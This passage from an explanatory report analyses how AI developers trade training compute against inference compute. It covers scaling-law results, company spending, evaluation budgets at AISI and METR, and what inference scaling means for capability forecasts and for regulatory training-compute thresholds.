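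The same split maximises output from a fixed budget. In a later analysis, Epoch AI treated the output of a fleet of AI systems as proportional to I · T^c, where c is the exchange rate, which it estimated at around 1 with substantial uncertainty. Maximising that product for a given T + I again gives T = c · I. Doubling the budget multiplies output by 2^(1+c), or about four, because the developer can run more copies of a better model.

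### Where the rule fails

The exchange rate only has to hold near the developer's current position, because the derivation depends on small changes. The derivation can fail at the edge of the range over which training and inference compute can be traded. A developer with enormous demand might use every known method of saving inference compute and still spend most of its compute on inference. Epoch AI considers this the most plausible way for its conclusion to be wrong.

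When demand is very low, the rule runs into the limit on how much training compute inference can replace. For 1,000 answers, the rule at a rate of 1.18 would cut GPT-3's training compute about 500-fold and raise the compute per answer about 1,500-fold. This saves 2.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, close to the practical limit of 2 to 3 that Villalobos and Atkinson suggested for most tasks. For even fewer answers, training would make up most of the total compute because no more of it could be replaced.

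The developer also has to choose T before knowing how many people will use the model. At a rate of 1.18, a forecast off by a factor of two in either direction wastes about 6% of the compute. A tenfold error wastes 78% if demand was higher than expected and 69% if it was lower, unless the developer trains a replacement.

Demand can be much higher than expected. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic's customers wanted more than its computers could supply. In Q3, the company secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, at a much higher price than under its multi-year contracts.

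Hardware costs change how a developer should divide FLOP between training and inference, but not how they should divide money. If a FLOP costs p times as much at inference as in training, the developer minimises T + p · I, and the best point is T = x · p · I. Spending on training is still x times spending on inference, but with x at 1.18 and p at 5, training gets 5.9 times as many FLOP as inference. Epoch AI notes that compute gets cheaper over time, which favours inference because most of it comes after training.

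### Training a model for its expected use

Expected use affects the shape of the training run as well as its size. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, began this line of work with an early version in 2023. Instead of fixing the training budget, as the Chinchilla law does, they fixed the loss and minimised

6 · N · D + 2 · N · D_inf

where D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process in use, prompts included. They found no closed formula for the answer, so they solved for it numerically.

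In the paper's main example, a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects 2 trillion tokens of inference. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead saves 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17% of the total compute for training and inference. The smaller model uses 2.4 × 10²² FLOP less for inference, so the extra training must take about 0.7 × 10²² FLOP.

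The split rule holds here too, provided x is the marginal rate. The 17% saving implies that the 7B model uses about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP for training and 2.8 × 10²² for inference. That ratio of 2 is close to the marginal rate on the Chinchilla curve, which is about 1.9 for a model shrunk by that much. At the Chinchilla-optimal size the rate is infinite, so any expected use justifies a slightly smaller model.

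Accounting for inference changes the best model size and amount of training data only slightly until the number of inference tokens approaches the number of training tokens. To match the quality of a 7B Chinchilla model and process 100 billion tokens at inference, the best choice is a 6B model trained on 1.18 times as much data. To match a 30B Chinchilla model and process 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6B model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which uses 28% less total compute.

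The case for smaller models is much stronger when budgets are measured in money rather than FLOP. To allow for slow memory access, Sardana and colleagues assumed that generation uses 1% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 50% in training. They also assumed that inference uses cheaper chips and lower-precision arithmetic, which offsets part of the added cost. For 2 trillion tokens of use, a 70B Chinchilla model needs 1.3% more FLOP than the most compute-efficient model of equal quality, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

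These savings depend on the Chinchilla law holding for small models trained on far more data than usual. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, from 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling throughout that range, though only the smallest model went beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter.

They took this as a lack of support for a "critical size", below which a model can't match a Chinchilla-optimal one however much data it is trained on. The evidence is weaker than they suggested, because the Chinchilla formula has such a limit, at about a tenth of the optimal size, even though the loss it predicts keeps falling as data grows.

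Their other finding is a reason for more caution about overtraining. When they fitted the formula only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the benefit of more data. Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted the original law almost entirely to such runs. The best models for heavy use may therefore be somewhat larger than calculated.

Developers had already moved well past 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 7B version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter, and the 8B version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion, or nearly 1,900.

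### Choosing the number of samples as well

Sardana and colleagues assumed that a model answers each request once. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (April 2026) adds repeated sampling, so that the developer chooses parameters, training tokens and samples together. Roberts and colleagues call the result train-to-test scaling laws. They set two separate limits:

- training: 6 · N · D ≤ C_train
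- inference: 2 · N · k ≤ C_inf

The second limit covers one token from each of k samples. A model half the size can draw twice as many.

One version of the law adds a sampling term, G · k^(−γ), to the Chinchilla loss. With both budgets fully used, a larger N leaves fewer training tokens and fewer samples. Setting the derivative with respect to log N to zero gives the best size:

α · A · N^(−α) = β · B · D^(−β) + γ · G · k^(−γ)

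The left side is the benefit of a larger model, which shrinks as N grows. The right side is the harm from having less data and fewer samples, which increases with N. Chinchilla's condition lacks the term for fewer samples, so including it always lowers the best N. The second version models accuracy directly.

Roberts and colleagues fitted the laws to 106 checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens. They took 85 from an earlier study and trained the other 21, which were heavily overtrained, themselves. The eight tasks were four public tests and four sets of 1,000 short questions that they generated with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Under both versions of the law, the best models are trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

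The strongest evidence comes from the trained models rather than the forecasts. The table compares the best overtrained model with the Chinchilla-optimal one on five of the tasks, using the same training budget (2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) and the same inference budget for both. The inference budget allows about 27 samples from a 37M-parameter model or one from a 901M-parameter model.

| Task | Overtrained model | pass@k | Chinchilla-optimal model | pass@k |
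|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting a missing word) | 37M | 49.9% | 455M | 27.3% |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 37M | 57.9% | 901M | 18.4% |
| Simple knowledge | 84M | 14.6% | 901M | 5.8% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 37M | 1.2% | 611M | 0.22% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 149M | 0.14% | 611M | 0.07% |

The overtrained models scored higher than the comparison models on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, the overtrained model had trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, and the comparison model on 21. On five of the tasks, however, the comparison was a 901M model, which gets only about 5 tokens per parameter at this budget. That model was too large even by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which may explain part of the gap on those tasks. The scores on ARC-Easy are too low to mean much.

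With the inference budget fixed, the Chinchilla-optimal models also did not improve steadily as the training budget grew. Each larger model could generate fewer samples, so a bigger training budget could make the whole system worse. The models chosen by the new laws improved with each increase in the training budget.

Both versions of the law gave predictions for the overtrained models that were too optimistic, with errors of 2.8% and 8.4%. Fine-tuning reduced the overtrained models' advantage, though on SciQ, after training on the answers alone, the best one still scored 66.8%, compared with 57.6% for the best Chinchilla model. The recommended sizes also moved partway back towards Chinchilla's, which fits earlier findings that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

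The recommendation may not apply to frontier models. Roberts and colleagues extended their forecasts to 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest training budget in their data, and tested only simple tasks.

The need for a verifier is a bigger limitation. On LAMBADA, a model that guesses a missing word 27 times gets credit if any guess is right, but a user with no answer key can't tell which guess is right. Without a reliable verifier, the sampling term should be much smaller at large k, so the best model should be larger. The case for small overtrained models is therefore strongest for work that can be checked reliably, such as code with good tests or formal proofs.

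The train-to-test laws also don't specify how large the two limits should be. A developer could set the limits with the split rule, multiplying C_inf by the number of tokens served to get total inference compute, and then use the laws to choose the model.

### How developers divide their compute

Few developers publish their split, and most available figures are in dollars. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI cites press reports of $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research compute and $1.8 billion for inference. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts the company's R&D compute higher, at about $5 billion, and projects about $9 billion for 2025.

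The rest of OpenAI's 2025 spending has to be estimated from indirect figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes a commitment of about $50 billion for 2026 as roughly triple the 2025 budget, which implies a 2025 total of about $17 billion. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* assumes that inference takes 40% of OpenAI's compute.

Epoch AI derived Anthropic's 2025 figures of $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference from press reports. The 2026 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). They include the outlet's own estimates of free use, which the table counts as inference, and of training, research and internal use.

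| Developer and period | Training and research | Inference for users | Training and research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4–5 billion | $1.8 billion | 69–74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | $6–8 billion | 54–60% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% |

The shares are within the range Epoch AI predicted, since neither training nor inference is ten times the other. They correspond to exchange rates between about 1.2 and 2.8 if the developers split their budgets optimally, but nothing shows that they do. Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose the split. As Tom's Hardware points out, Anthropic also had too little capacity to serve all its customers, so the low inference share partly reflects a shortage.

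"Training and research" also covers much more than the T in the rule. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to final training runs. If experiments grow in proportion to the final run, they raise the compute needed for training by a constant factor, and the rule applies to the sum of experiments and the final run. If they mainly produce better methods for later models, they don't belong in the calculation for one model.

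Accounting differs between the companies too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the compute when cloud partners such as Amazon sell access to its models, while OpenAI did not before 2026. OpenAI's inference figures for 2024 and 2025 therefore leave out some use of its models.

Timing matters most for a company growing this fast, because the rule compares a model's training with its own later use, while the accounts compare training for future models with the use of current ones. Anthropic's inference spending, including free use, grew about 2.7-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If training comes six months before the use it supports, which is only a guess, that use costs about 1.6 times as much as current use. The 2026 ratio of training to inference spending then falls from 2 to about 1.2, which makes training's share 55%.

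## What the exchange rate implies for capability forecasts

Forecasters can use the exchange rate to estimate when a capability will appear and how much it will cost to use. Suppose a future model with ten times the training compute will solve some problem in one ordinary answer. At an exchange rate of x, a present model may already be able to solve it with 10^x times as much inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson drew this conclusion in 2023. They noted that successive GPT models differed by about two orders of magnitude of training compute, and thought extra inference could cover that gap on some tasks. Safety researchers could then study a capability before it became available at scale, and AI companies could use it early to speed up their own research.

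### How long the lead lasts

Let a capability need Δ OOM more training compute than today's best model has. Training compute grows by g OOM a year, and the price of a FLOP falls by h OOM a year. After t years the best model is still Δ − g·t short, so the price of an answer, in OOM above what the future model's answer would cost at today's prices, is

x · (Δ − g · t) − h · t

This premium shrinks by x·g + h OOM every year. A buyer who will pay a premium of P OOM therefore gets the capability P / (x·g + h) years before a buyer who waits for the premium to disappear.

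The table gives the lead for a 100-fold premium. Fivefold growth is Epoch AI's estimate for language-model pretraining from 2020 to 2024, which Ord cites in his essay for Forethought. The twofold growth and the yearly halving of prices are hypothetical rates, included for comparison.

| Exchange rate | Training grows 5× a year, constant FLOP price | Training grows 5×, FLOP price halves | Training grows 2×, constant FLOP price | Training grows 2×, FLOP price halves |
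|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 years | 3.1 years | 13.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 1.2 | 2.4 years | 1.8 years | 5.5 years | 3.0 years |
| 2 | 1.4 years | 1.2 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |

Extra test-time compute can let a model reach a capability before a larger model reaches it without the extra compute. This lead is longer when the exchange rate is low, because the same amount of extra test-time compute replaces more training compute. Slow growth in training compute also lengthens the lead, but only because the larger model arrives later.

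The limited span of the trade rules out the longest leads. At a rate of 0.5 and constant prices, a 100-fold premium would have to replace 4 OOM of training compute to give the 5.7-year lead in the first row. Villalobos and Atkinson expected extra inference to save only about 1 OOM in most language tasks, which is 1.4 years of fivefold growth. They put the ceiling for combined techniques at around 2 to 3 OOM, or at most 4.3 years, so the 5.7-year lead is out of reach unless answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise limits the trade to "often a few orders of magnitude". Villalobos and Atkinson did not expect extra inference to supply specific facts, or narrow skills such as knowing which words rhyme, so tasks that depend on these would have no lead.

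Cheaper computation also speeds up progress for a buyer with a fixed budget. If the price halves each year, the same money buys 0.3 OOM more inference each year. At an exchange rate of 1.2 OOM of inference per OOM of training, that replaces 0.25 OOM of training compute. The capability the buyer can afford then improves as if training compute were growing ninefold a year instead of fivefold, until more inference can no longer substitute for training.

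### Testing models at several budgets

Evaluators can look for such leads by running one model with different token limits. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. AISI summarises the results as an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

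According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the best models have a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier found that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens doubled every 4.7 months. The sevenfold increase from 2 to 14 hours is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at that pace. Testing with 20 times as many tokens therefore showed roughly the horizon that models would reach with 2.5 million tokens a year later, if that pace held.

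That estimate is rough. AISI noted in May 2026 that the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. The newest models had also moved well above the old trend, which would shorten the lead. And the trend reflects better training methods as well as more compute, so the preview can't be converted into an exchange rate.

Runs with large token budgets can be inexpensive. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated company networks, performance was still improving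 at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a horizon doubles every 4 months at the smaller budget, a trend 60% steeper doubles it every 2.5 months. Over two years, the horizon would grow 64-fold at the smaller budget and about 780-fold at the larger one.

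In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this pattern extends beyond cybersecurity. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. Models could submit more than one answer, and in half the runs they were told whether each one was correct. The last column shows the average gain divided by the increase in budget.

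| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
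| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that models have little left to gain on the two software benchmarks. For TerminalBench, that conclusion mostly reflects how little the budget was increased. Scores rose nearly as much per order of magnitude of budget as they did on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the budget limit. The FrontierMath figure is rough, because the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

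Some of the gains from test-time compute depend on having a way to check answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when they did not. The smaller figure is the better guide for forecasts about work that nobody can check easily.

Newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. They also used fewer tokens, but less consistently. This limits how well we can forecast newer models' capabilities by giving older models a large test-time budget. If an older model fails a task at every budget tested, running it longer would not have revealed that its successor could solve it.

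METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI performance on long tasks, reviewed ways to report a capability that varies with spending. A score at one fixed budget is adequate when extra spending barely changes it, but misleading when extra spending would still raise it. METR has set the token limits for its own time horizons high enough for success rates to level off. Its horizons therefore measure something different from AISI's horizon at 2.5 million tokens, and a forecaster shouldn't put both on one trend line.

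Whether performance plateaus also depends on how the agent uses its tokens. AISI notes that METR's results suggest gains at high budgets may not extend to all software tasks. Joel Becker explains in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that performance on a single attempt typically levels off on a logarithmic time axis, while several shorter, independent attempts can keep improving it.

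METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) proposes comparing agents with people at equal cost. The expenditure horizon is the budget above which human labour gives better results than an agent. METR illustrated it with a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, in which each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An early capability matters economically only if the agent can deliver it for less than the human labour would cost.

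### Ord's extrapolation from RL to pretraining

Ord used the exchange rate to forecast how much scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) could improve models. Each GPT generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. He treated a 100-fold increase in training compute as equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference compute. He also read the o1 charts as showing that RL compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same gain. By this estimate, an improvement the size of one GPT step would need 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

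In a later version, Ord credits the 1,000-fold figure to Jones and to Villalobos and Atkinson. But Jones's rate gives only 15², or 225, over the two orders of magnitude (OOM) of training that Ord needs. Squaring 225 gives about 50,000 times more RL compute, a twentieth of Ord's million-fold figure. Villalobos and Atkinson's AlphaCode estimate of 1.5 OOM of inference per OOM of training does give 1,000, but it covers only 1 OOM of training. For tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts, they expected 2 to 3 OOM of inference to replace about 2 OOM of training, so 1,000 is the top of their range.

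If x is the rate for pretraining and y the rate for RL, the RL compute for a GPT-sized step must grow by a factor of 10^(2x/y). Because both rates are in the exponent, small changes matter a great deal:

| Rate for pretraining (x) | Inference worth 100× pretraining | RL increase if y = 0.5 | RL increase if y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100× | 10,000× | 100× |
| 1.18 (Jones) | 225× | 50,000× | 225× |
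| 1.5 (Ord) | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 1,000× |
| 2 | 10,000× | 100,000,000× | 10,000× |

Ord's conclusion that RL can't deliver such a step still holds after the correction to Jones's rate. He illustrated a millionfold increase as replacing every chip in xAI's 200,000-chip data centre with five data centres of that size, and running them on five years of the world's electricity. A 50,000-fold increase would take one such data centre for every four chips and three months of the world's electricity, which is still far out of reach.

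A steeper RL curve would overturn this conclusion. Epoch AI objected that better algorithms can double the RL slope, which would raise y to 1. At Jones's rate, the step would then need 225 times as much RL compute. If RL and pretraining compute started out equal, total training compute would rise about 113-fold, similar to the increase between earlier GPT generations.

The two rates also measure inference differently, with the AlphaCode rate using extra samples and the o1 rate of 0.5 using longer reasoning. For o1, matching one order of magnitude of RL compute took about 1.4 orders of magnitude of extra samples. Measuring both in samples gives 10^(3/1.4), or about 140 times more RL compute. That figure is no more reliable than Ord's, since it combines results from a programming contest and a maths exam, but it shows how little the data constrain the answer.

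Ord estimated that by late 2025 RL compute had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling total training costs. He expected one or two more cheap improvements, after which progress would depend mainly on inference. AISI's results give some evidence against a slowdown so far. In May 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had significantly outperformed its trend for cyber capabilities at a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens. A higher limit can't explain the improvement, although newer models may have used more of the tokens available. The improvement could have come from pretraining or better methods, so it doesn't test Ord's estimate for RL.

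### The falling price of a fixed capability

Ord also worried that developers can spread training costs over many users, while inference costs recur with every answer. Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the cost of any given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. If building a complex piece of economic software cost $50,000 with the first AI system able to do it, a 10-fold annual decline would cut the cost to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

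At these rates, a 100-fold premium lasts 2 to 2.9 years. The faster declines of 27- and 73-fold a year in Ruiloba Portilla's study for MIRI would shorten that to 13 to 17 months. All these rates already include the effect of better training, so they replace the whole of x·g + h in the formula for the lead.

Epoch AI's main example is the fall in tokens needed to score 27% on FrontierMath between April and December 2025. The newer model had a higher price per token, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Distillation into smaller models, more concise reasoning, better software and cheaper chips all contribute to the decline. Epoch AI cautions that it may slow, because very small models may never become good general agents. Distilled models also tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

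This answers Ord's concern about any one capability, but not about the frontier. METR quotes a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the best available performance keeps getting more expensive to reach, even as fixed capabilities become far cheaper.

Inference bills can also rise because AI is doing larger tasks, meaning ones that would take a person longer. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from AI using more compute relative to the cost of human labor for the same task. Only the second makes AI less competitive with people. Redwood Research expects compute to grow roughly in proportion to task length.

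AISI's figures for how token use grows with task length conflict. It reports a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, which implies that a task 60 times as long would take 18 to 60 times as many tokens. Yet its examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one, a roughly thousandfold increase. Per hour of human work, long tasks cost no more than short ones if the exponent is right, but much more if the examples are. In the second case, long projects would be the last on which AI became cheaper than people.

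### Training-compute thresholds in regulation

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. When Ord reviewed them in October 2025, the EU AI Act set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and California's SB 53 set its at 10²⁶, as had a US executive order no longer in force. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists inference as one of four ways around such rules, alongside fine-tuning, reusing existing models and expanding them.

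Ord argued in his Forethought essay that inference scaling could break this approach. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference and perform like a model trained with 10²⁷. This assumes that each OOM of training can be replaced by 1.33 OOM of inference, over a span of 3 OOM of training. Villalobos and Atkinson expected trades that large only where answers are easy to check, and estimated that replacing 3 to 4 OOM of training would take 5 to 6 OOM of inference. Ord's example is therefore optimistic about both how much training inference can replace and how much inference that takes.

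*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a later report for the research organisation GovAI, takes the milder view that inference scaling complicates thresholds but doesn't justify abandoning them. Its reasons are that models above a threshold also benefit from inference, and that the gains from many techniques level off. Regulators could add a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, or test capabilities directly with large inference budgets. Ord thinks the EU law allows the second option but SB 53 does not. A rule that counted inference would be harder to apply, because it would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

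The GovAI report also considers the effects of reaching a capability early through expensive inference. If each answer takes 100 times more inference, the chips that trained the model can run only a hundredth as many copies. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than human workers, which would give researchers and governments time to study the systems before they spread. Stolen model weights would also be worth less to a thief who wanted to run the model at scale.

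*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* gives a reason to expect less delay. If laboratories use similar amounts of compute for training and inference, they can generate an enormous number of tokens. AI could then contribute more to AI research than people do, even while each token is still worth less than a second of human thought. Needing a lot of compute per task would slow this down only if the research depended on a few very hard steps.

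High prices protect least against harms that require only a few answers from a model. Ord gives the example of someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons. A run at 100 times AISI's average of $10 would still cost only $1,000.

Ruiloba Portilla defends thresholds with data from public benchmarks. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and he takes the flattening of scores at high token counts as evidence of a limit on what inference can add. Such a limit would make a jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ less likely. But his data mix different models and leave out repeated sampling. The token budget at which scores peaked also grew over time on AIME and Humanity's Last Exam.

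Diminishing returns to test-time compute are less of an obstacle when a model is only one order of magnitude short of the training compute needed to reach a threshold. His GPQA Diamond data imply that such a model would need 14 times as many tokens to make up the gap. If the cost per token falls 5- to 10-fold a year, that decline would offset the extra tokens in 14 to 20 months.

A training-compute threshold therefore needs a margin for extra inference. Suppose a regulator wants to catch every system that can do what a 10²⁶ FLOP model does, and expects some users to pay for 100 times more inference. If replacing one order of magnitude of training takes 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference, those users can replace 1.7 orders of magnitude of training, so the threshold has to be about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At an exchange rate of 2, it can be 10²⁵ FLOP. The margin should grow as inference gets cheaper,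 until it reaches the most training compute that inference can replace.

### Inference that produces training data

Developers can also use extra inference to improve the next model. They run a model for a long time on each problem, keep the best answers, and train a new model to give answers of that quality directly. They pay for the extra inference once, when they create the data, and users of the new model don't need it. The high price per answer limits how far an early capability can spread, but it would offer little protection once the new model was trained.

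AlphaGo Zero improved by learning to imitate its own search. Ord calculates that it went through about 1,160 rounds of this process, since it played 29 million games with an update every 25,000. Within 36 hours it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

Whether language models can improve in the same way is uncertain. Go has a definite winner, and mathematics and programming have checkable answers, but most other work has neither. Ord adds that gains might run out after a few rounds, or that each round might need a larger model. As of October 2025 he had seen no laboratory succeed with repeated rounds, which he took as a reason for doubt.

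Ruiloba Portilla considers this route a bigger challenge to thresholds than extra inference for users. Developers are training smaller models on more data, and the cost of running them is falling, so long worked solutions are getting cheap to produce. He acknowledges that these trends show only that laboratories could repeat the cycle, since public data can't establish whether they are doing so.

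The compute involved can be small compared with pretraining. A model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to write 10 million solutions of 100,000 tokens each, which is 2% of the EU's threshold. MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would limit post-training to 10²³ FLOP. Writing these solutions would exceed that limit, but only if inspectors counted data generation as post-training.

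Ord says that inference during training counts towards the EU threshold. But the law requires oversight only once a developer places the model on the EU market, so a laboratory could improve a model through many rounds of internal use before regulators learned of it. He therefore suggests requiring companies to disclose what their systems can currently do and how they plan to improve them in the near term.
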